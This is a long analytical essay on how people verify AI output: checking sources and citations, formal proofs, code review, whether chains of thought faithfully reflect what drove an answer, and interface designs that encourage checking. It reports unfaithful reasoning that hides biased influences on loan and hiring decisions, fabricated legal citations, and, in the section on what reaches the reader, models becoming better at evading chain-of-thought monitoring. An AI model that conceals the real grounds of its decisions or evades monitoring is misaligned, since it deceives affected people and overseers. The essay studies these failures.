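In practice *d* is the hardest number to estimate, because a check may reliably catch one kind of error and miss another completely.

| Evidence | Quick check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source passage | Read the passage | The passage says what the AI claims | Whether the source is right, or other passages contradict it |
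| Citation | Look up the name | The source exists | Whether it supports the claim |
| Formal proof | Run the checking software | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Computer program | Run the tests | The program works in the tested cases | What it does in other cases |

### Source passages and model explanations

Irons and colleagues found that people accepted far fewer wrong answers when given an article or extracts than when given an AI's explanation. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had made a similar comparison in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using claims that people had written to fool others. They asked 80 online workers to judge whether the claims were true using Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's explanations, or both. ChatGPT was given the same passages, and its verdicts were right 78%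 of the time.

| What people saw with the claim | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), but they took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. Si and colleagues still consider passages more reliable when mistakes are serious. By their figures, for every 100 claims, replacing explanations with passages would prevent about four mistakes where ChatGPT was wrong and cause about six where it was right. Their view therefore makes sense if the AI's errors fall where mistakes do the most harm, or if the AI is less than about 70% accurate, since people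 would then make fewer mistakes with passages.

The passages were a weak check because the search found all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was right less often when evidence was missing, so people were more likely to lack evidence when its verdict was wrong and they most needed it. About 27% of its wrong verdicts came with incomplete passages, compared with about 16% of its right ones.

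When people with only an explanation did catch an error, they most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim, worded oddly on purpose, was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then gave the same two places for his death and burial. The experiment used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those now in use, and newer models may not contradict themselves so plainly. Each version had only 16 participants.

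A chart may work better than a passage when the claim is a statistic. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser tool that combined AI verdicts with tables and charts of the underlying data. Participants mainly used the charts to check the AI's conclusions. Their trust grew when several tools agreed, which is reasonable only if the tools would not all make the same mistake.

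### Citations that exist and citations that support

A lawyer can usually find out whether a court decision exists by typing its name into a legal database. To find out whether it supports her argument, she has to read the relevant part and check that no later court has overturned it. Pfefferkorn, in an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, lists errors in court filings, including invented cases, false quotations from real cases, misrepresentations of real cases and reliance on cases that are no longer good law.

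Looking up case names becomes a less useful check as AI products stop inventing cases. Suppose six of every 100 citations are faulty, four because the case does not exist and two because a real case says something else. Looking up the names catches four of the six errors, so *d*, the share of errors caught, is about 0.67. If the developer then connects the model to a database of real cases and it stops inventing them, *d* falls to zero. A lawyer who still looks up every name will do as much work as before but catch none of the remaining errors.

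Connecting a model to a database does not guarantee that its answers are sound. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools built this way hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures describe earlier versions of the products. A single rate also doesn't show how often the tools cited a real case that didn't support the claim, the error hardest for a lawyer to catch.

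Cases invented by AI continue to reach the courts. The legal scholar Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a party relied on content that an AI had made up. His entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, records ten invented cases from ChatGPT. The list had 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill (2026).

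Some of this growth may reflect judges checking citations more carefully, and the list leaves out fake citations that no court discussed. But in a separate count, Law360 Canada (2026) also found a steep rise in Canadian decisions that flagged non-existent cases, from seven in 2024 to 80 in 2025, with another 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

These filings are hard to explain with the decision rule. In *Gregoire v. Board of Trustees of SF BART*, decided in California in May 2026, Charlotin records one invented case and a $1,000 penalty. The court also ordered the lawyer to take further legal education and to send the order to the client and the bar. If looking up a case name takes $5 of a lawyer's time and catches every invented citation, avoiding the penalty alone would justify the check whenever more than one citation in 200 was invented. Lawyers who skip it are either not weighing costs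 and benefits or assuming that invented citations almost never occur. That assumption is easy to make because a citation with party names, a court and a date looks like something a person copied from a record. The list contains only failures, so it can't show what share of lawyers skip the check.

### Formal proofs

Mathematics offers the strongest checks, but only for part of the work. When OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that they were hard to verify without expert review. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten other problems, each open for at least ten years, this time including versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

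A Lean author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the software will accept the gap with a warning. Quartz (2026) reported that the published files contained no such gaps. For errors in the derivation, *d* is therefore close to 1, and anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check with little effort. Specialists would need far longer to verify the accompanying 249-page manuscript by hand.

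But the software checks only the statement it receives. Mathematicians believe, for example, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2. Someone might mistakenly write the formal statement as "there is a prime *p* such that *p* + 2 is also prime". Lean would correctly accept a proof that uses 3 and 5, but the original problem would remain unsolved. Real mistakes can be much less obvious. In Lean's usual arithmetic for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula can look right to a mathematician but mean something else in Lean.

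OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the AI produced the mathematical arguments and the company's staff helped translate the proofs into Lean. An outside mathematician has good reason to examine that translation, but she can focus on ten statements and their definitions instead of checking every step of ten proofs.

This division of labour works only if people can state the question exactly. Claims such as "this patient has dengue" and "this contract protects the tenant" have no agreed formal version, so doctors and lawyers cannot hand most of their checking to software in the same way.

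### Code review

Programmers can test software automatically, but a faulty program can pass every test someone thinks to write, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Many companies therefore also rely on code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change (a pull request) before it joins the shared code.

Reviewers report that they examine AI-written changes more closely than human-written ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. When asked what would be enough evidence to approve a change, 55.2% chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves if an AI had written it, compared with 28.5% if a person had. If they were still uncertain, 43.9% would block an AI's change and 19.4% would block a person's. They were also more likely to rewrite part of the code to check it when an AI had written it, and checking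 this way starts to take as much effort as doing the work.

Experiments give less reason for confidence. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as human or AI work. The labels had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. The large mazes had a similar effect on people who saw no route.

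*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company where AI greatly increased the amount of code to review. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. After ten months, output had nearly doubled, and AI had written about 90% of the changes.

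The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. If all these comparisons start from early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

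The *c* in the decision rule had risen, because an hour a reviewer spent on one change now left more of the others unreviewed. She therefore had reason to check less, even if the AI was no more accurate than before.

The lost reviews did no obvious damage. The share of changes that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually committed to AI, so its experience may not be typical.

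Open-source AI projects show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, both before coding agents arrived and up to mid-2026. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared in results weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of it.

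The stable figures at He and colleagues' company have two plausible explanations. The reviews that disappeared may have been catching very little, in which case dropping them was sensible. Or they may have been catching the kind of errors that now go unnoticed in the code, since developers undo a bad change only if someone discovers the problem. The company could find out by having people carefully review a random sample of the unread changes and count the defects.

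## Whether the stated reasoning is what produced the answer

A mathematician who has confirmed a proof doesn't need to know how the AI found it, which is why Kirchner and colleagues could train models to be legible without explaining how the models work. But some answers can't be checked this way. If a program refuses a loan, the applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid it. Like a judge with a risk score, she can only ask whether the decision rested on proper grounds, and the stated reasons may be her only evidence. She can rely on those reasons only if they are faithful to what produced the decision.

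Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Researchers often treat this text as if it showed how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among medical AI papers, at 16 of 42 (38%).

### An impeccable reason for a biased decision

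Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. Bank policy is to approve people whose debt payments take less than 35% of their income, refuse those above 45%, and use judgement in between. Ms Novak's payments take 40%, and she has held her job for six years. The model refuses her, and its stated reason is that "debt payments of 40% leave little margin if interest rates rise". The figure is right, the concern is sensible and the policy allows a refusal.

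An auditor then submits the same application under the name Baker. The model approves it because "debt payments of 40% are manageable given six years of steady employment", which is as good a reason as the one given for the refusal. Both applications contained the 40% figure, so it can't be why the bank treated them differently, even if a sound reason may justify a refusal whatever produced it.

The auditor could read every refusal the bank has issued, find each reason true and relevant, and still miss the bias. She has to compare matched cases to detect it, for example by submitting 1,000 applications twice and changing only the name.

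| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Approved under both names | 600 |
| Refused under both names | 340 |
| Approved only under a name like Baker | 50 |
| Approved only under a name like Novak | 10 |

The model approves 65% of applications under names like Baker and 61% under names like Novak. The results differed in 60 pairs, and in 50 of those the model approved only the application under the name like Baker. If names made no difference, the 60 pairs should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a million times. The model refused 390 applications under names like Novak, so the name decided about one in eight of those refusals, or fewer if the model's answers also vary from run to run. Nobody could tell from the refusal letters which refusals depended on the name.

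Before language models existed, Bertrand and Mullainathan used matched comparisons to measure the effect of race on job prospects, sending out identical résumés under different names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces its method to their study. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure and tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model proposes features that might sway a decision, and the software then produces versions of each application with and without the feature.

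In one of their loan cases, which closely resembles the invented one, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, but neither explanation mentioned religion. In one response, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was described as an insurmountable concern. In the other, the same ratio was described as outweighed by creditworthiness. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the reasoning mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time.

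The method covers only the features selected for testing, whether by a person or a model, and a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended feature. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate features for this reason. The method also excludes any feature that is usually mentioned in the reasoning, even if only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes described applicants' demographic details as irrelevant to the loan, and only a comparison of its decisions could show whether those details had affected them.

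*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found even less disclosure in hiring. Karvonen and Marks told Claude 4 Sonnet not to discriminate, then looked at 63 résumés for which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. They suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on problems a model can't solve without writing out the steps. A model can easily write a plausible case for or against a résumé, whatever drove its decision.

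### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

A matched comparison can also measure faithfulness if the researcher plants the influence. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is

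switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers.

If a hint changes 30 out of 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30, the acknowledgment rate is 40%. This rate excludes the 70 answers that didn't change.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They swayed models' answers with cues such as an authority's suggestion or a pattern in the position of the right answers, and the models' explanations did not mention the cues, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on newer models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that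 left out the hint tended to be longer, so length isn't a reliable sign of openness.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to measure how often the models acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, software searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three models judged the remaining cases. The table gives the rates for some of the models.

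| Model | Chen and colleagues | Young, single judge | Young, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | not tested | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | not tested | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | not tested | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | not tested | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | not tested | 39.7% | 37.1% |

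These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored nearly twice as high in Young's version as in the original. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed. Young's two methods of measuring also gave different rates, 53.9% and 97.3%, when the hint was a professor's opinion, probably partly because a model can mention the professor without indicating that the professor's opinion settled the answer. A buyer therefore can't reliably compare two products using faithfulness rates from different tests. But with either method, every model left out some of the hints that changed its answers.

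Unfaithful reasoning also appears without artificially planted hints. In 2025, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* described models that were asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately and sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. As with Novak and Baker, a reader who saw only one of the arguments would have no reason to suspect it.

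### What reaches the reader

The person affected by a decision may see only the final answer, which often discloses less than the reasoning before it. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
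|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case. Its reasoning contained such words 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. The search was crude because it counted words such as "source" and "pattern" regardless of what they referred to. Reasoning is also usually much longer than an answer, so it is more likely to contain these words by accident. The true gap may be smaller, but accidental matches are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

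Some providers release a summary instead of the raw reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary may drop the hesitations and corrections that would have alerted a reader, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure this loss, but results about raw reasoning are still weak evidence about the summaries people read.

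The raw reasoning of some leading models may also be becoming less informative. Developers read it to look for misbehaviour, and the better this works, the more monitorable they call the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. They therefore don't show that Astra hides the reasons for its answers from ordinary users. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that developers need other ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI documentation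 reporting that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

### Whether imperfect reasoning is still evidence

Some researchers think the hint tests have made people too pessimistic. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network's answer, so leaving out the hint doesn't prove that the stated steps played no part.

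The study replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer then changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. The study also had small models answer the same question repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model acknowledged it in almost 90% of cases at least once in 16 attempts, though two others stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or data tags, extra attempts made little difference.

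Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning. The bank's model might work the same way, with the name Novak leading it to focus on the debt and then refuse because of it. The stated reason would have helped produce the refusal, but it would not explain why the model treated Novak and Baker differently. Because it omits the deciding factor, the explanation would be no better for the applicant than a false one.

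*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, offers a more practical defence. The researchers gave models mathematics problems they could not otherwise solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complicated that the models needed to write out steps to use them. In 21,272 such runs, the researchers found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the steps and its use of the clue. They also built an AI detector that read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which the model used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it didn't.

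This is good evidence that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer when it can't do the task without that reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about loan decisions. A model that solves a hard problem writes something very different from one that works backwards from a clue, whereas the refusal of Ms Novak's application reads exactly like an honest refusal on the same facts. The models often didn't mention the simple clues, which they could use without writing anything down, and a name on an application is at least as simple. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and tested models from 2025.

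If hidden clues were rare, a flag from even a detector this accurate would not establish that a particular decision relied on one. If one decision in 100 relied on a hidden clue, only about one in five flagged decisions would have done so, just as most of the patients flagged for dengue in Oslo did not have it.

A reader can also miss errors in reasoning that is fully visible. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. In one of their studies, Li and colleagues asked three AI judges to assess another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The judges had the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, but they matched human experts' ratings on only 42% of one model's analyses. Rating every analysis correct would have matched the experts on 53%. In one case, the model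 reported that an end-of-text character inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. All three judges accepted this, but the error could not occur because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at that character.

### What a person deciding one case can conclude

If the reasoning cites an improper ground, such as the applicant's religion, the loan officer has a strong reason to set the decision aside. If it cites none, what she can conclude depends on how often the reasoning mentions such a ground when there is one. Suppose an improper factor decides 10% of cases, and the text never cites one that played no part. If *m* is the share of improper decisions in which the text mentions the factor, the chance that a clean-looking decision is improper is

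0.1(1 − *m*) ÷ [0.1(1 − *m*) + 0.9].

The table applies this to the measured rates.

| Text and task | *m* | Chance that a clean-looking decision is improper |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, quiz questions with hints (Young) | 87.8% | 1.3% |
| Final answer, the same questions (Young) | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Reasoning, loans and religion (Arcuschin and colleagues) | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Reasoning, résumés (Karvonen and Marks) | 0% | 10% |

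The rates come from different models and methods, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But clean reasoning was most reassuring on quiz questions, where a reader could look up the answer, and almost no help on loan and résumé decisions, where the reader has to trust how the answer was produced.

The loan officer can still use the stated reasons to catch mistakes of fact. If Ms Novak's payments really take 30% of her income, the refusal is wrong whether or not the model relied on that figure. To test whether her name affected the decision, the officer can change it and run the application several times under each name. A consistent difference in the results would be good evidence of bias in this case. If there is none, the officer has ruled out the name but not the address, the writing style or anything else that stayed the same. Ms Novak usually can't run this test, even where the law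 entitles her to an explanation, because the bank controls the model.

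## How to get people to check

A legible answer helps only if someone reads it looking for mistakes, and many people skip even easy checks. In the question-answering research, participants opened a linked source only about a quarter of the time, and some lawyers still file briefs without looking up the cases in them. A loan officer who reruns an application under a different name is doing far more work than that, and nobody required it of her.

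Access to an AI's answer can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

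In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across all the groups with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some of them away from correct answers.

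These experiments provide less evidence about checking itself, because participants had little to check the AI against except their own memories, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere. Following an AI is also sensible if it is usually right, and participants may have assumed that this one was. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might be smaller with a more reliable AI. According to IBM Think, the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

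Requiring a person to approve the AI's work does not ensure that she examines it. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami et al., 2026) describes a tool that drafts literature reviews and stops at set points until a researcher approves the draft. Of 63 people who tried it briefly, 22 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. The study recorded what they said they would do, and some of them might be more careful with a review that had their own name on it.

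### Making people answer or wait first

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty judgments. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how designers of AI tools have adopted them. A doctor who makes her own diagnosis before seeing the program's can compare the two, and a delay may allow the same comparison if she uses the time to form a view.

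Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Depending on the forcing design, participants answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it or had to click to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

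When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion from the start agreed with it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. People in the forcing designs agreed with it 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so the forcing designs undid less than half of the loss in accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Xu and colleagues also found no significant difference in final accuracy between people who answered before seeing a diagnosis and people who answered after seeing it.

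Overall accuracy in choosing the ingredient hardly changed, at 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing. Since accuracy rose where the AI was wrong, it must have fallen slightly where the AI was right. Calculating roughly from the averages, people agreed with correct suggestions about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. The acceptance gap therefore grew from about 8 points to 19. Forcing helped people tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, but because the AI was right three times out of four, the small loss on correct suggestions nearly cancelled the gain on wrong ones.

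Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average, they also trusted them less and wanted to use them less, though not significantly. But people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by customer ratings could easily choose the less safe one. Delays also add up, since a doctor who waits 30 seconds on each of 100 cases a day loses 50 minutes.

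The benefit may also depend on the person. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of wholly correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. However, both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a study in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who get less enjoyment from demanding thought.

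### Paying people to be right

Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments showed that people accept fewer wrong answers when accuracy pays more. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues tried both rewards and penalties. Some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the last experiment, in which the AI's answer appeared automatically. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct and declined answers.

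| Group | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| AI, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if you have a better than 50% chance of being right. People with AI answered 93% of the questions and got about 15% of those right, losing an average of 6.5 cents per question. People without AI lost less than a cent per question.

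Having money at stake doubled the share of correct answers among people with AI, but this doesn't show that they became better at judging its advice, because the advice was nearly always wrong and anyone who ignored it more often would have improved. In the two experiments where people had to ask for advice, those with money at stake asked for it less. A doctor who reacted to a penalty by ignoring a program that is right 90% of the time would probably do worse.

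Reminding people of the money at stake may matter more than the amount. When the researchers explained the payments only at the start, money had no detectable effect on how often people declined to answer. When they included a reminder with every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. The two experiments also differed in other ways; for example, only the earlier one asked people how confident they were. Still, this could help explain why court penalties have not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases, since nothing reminds lawyers of the penalty while they are reading a draft.

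Ten cents is a small stake, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't know whether larger sums or a threat to someone's reputation would have more effect. They cite research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people relied less on faulty automated aids when held accountable for accuracy. Both incentives and accountability require someone to establish the right answer afterwards, which takes time and is sometimes impossible.

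### Telling people when the AI was wrong

Feedback could teach people which answers to doubt, whereas a penalty may only make them doubt every answer. Shaw and Nave combined feedback with pay in one of the three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants solved puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. For example, a notebook and a pen cost $12 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people will think the pen costs $2, but it costs $1, because with a $2 pen the notebook would cost $12 and the total would be $14.

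The 450 Prolific participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group got neither the rewards nor the feedback. The figures below cover only puzzles on which people opened the assistant.

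| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

People with pay and feedback accepted more of the right advice and much less of the wrong advice, so they had not just become warier of the AI. They also did better on a puzzle without AI (64.2% against 42.4%), which suggests that part of the benefit came from working harder on the puzzles. The experiment can't show whether the pay or the feedback mattered more. People with both still accepted more than half of the wrong advice, even though anyone can check an answer to such a puzzle in seconds.

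Many professionals never get feedback this quickly, or at all. A bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study did not learn even from outcomes that contradicted them. Training before the work begins avoids this problem, but the evidence that it works is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* covers trials without AI. In one, mental health professionals who had learned about common errors of judgment made fewer diagnostic mistakes in written cases. In another, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' mistakes.

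A warning is the simplest form of training. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports studies in which some participants read a short general warning before talking to an AI that tried to change their beliefs. As the title indicates, the warning helped protect them. But resisting persuasion is a different skill from telling right answers from wrong ones, and someone who resists all of an AI's arguments will also resist the good ones.

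### Showing the case on both sides

A reader who sees only the case for an answer has to think of the objections herself. If she also sees the case against it, she can look at the points where the two conflict. Irving and colleagues proposed debate between AI systems in 2018, hoping it would let people judge questions they could not answer alone. Their theory was that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

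Carro and colleagues review early tests of debate, which gave mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages. When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, debate did better than a single AI adviser, and Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly.

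In Carro and colleagues' own experiments, also with Prolific participants, people had no source text. Accuracy rose by about 16 points after a debate and did not rise after a single adviser's case, but part of this gain may not have come from the arguments. The debate group started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing again would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. The two groups' final scores differed by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance because each group had fewer than 100 people.

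Combining several people's judgments helped more. When the researchers turned individual answers into group votes and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. To get this benefit, an organisation would have to pay several people to read each debate, which in these experiments could run to 600 words on a single claim.

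Two-sided arguments have another cost when the AI is usually right, because a good case against a correct answer will persuade some readers to reject it. Si and colleagues' fact-checking results show when this cost outweighs the benefit. If ChatGPT's accuracy is *p*, their figures imply that two-sided arguments lead to more correct judgments than a one-sided explanation when

73*p* + 56(1 − *p*) > 87*p* + 35(1 − *p*),

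which requires *p* to be below 60%. Above that, two-sided arguments make sense only if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it would have to do at least six times as much harm. A hospital might reserve such arguments for the few decisions where a mistake could kill someone.

### Marking the doubtful parts

Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer should help readers focus on what most needs checking. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) with 400 Prolific workers, who answered LSAT questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half the advice was wrong. For one group, words that the model had given a low probability were highlighted in red or pink. A second group saw a fixed reminder to verify the information. A third read an argument that never stated its answer, so they had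 to work out which option it supported.

The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 |

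Highlighting mostly made people accept less advice, whether it was right or wrong. With highlighting, people's confidence also rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had chosen well. One likely reason is that the colours marked unlikely words rather than doubtful claims. A model can split its probability between "roughly" and "about", which makes each word look uncertain, yet give a high probability to a false date.

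The plain reminder did best and was the only change that significantly improved discernment (p = .04). That result needs to be replicated, because each person answered only two LSAT questions and none of the changes improved discernment in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. With that many comparisons, one could easily reach significance by chance. Bo and colleagues also expect that people who see the same reminder every day will learn to ignore it. Participants found the advice less helpful with any of the three changes, and they took considerably longer when they had to work out the unstated answer.

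Contradictions may be a better target for highlighting. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), they suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. This would not help people catch a wrong answer that is consistent. *AI Watchdog* describes another approach, in which the AI phrased its assessment as a question. People then judged better than they did with a causal explanation or no feedback.

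### Haste, volume and long runs of good advice

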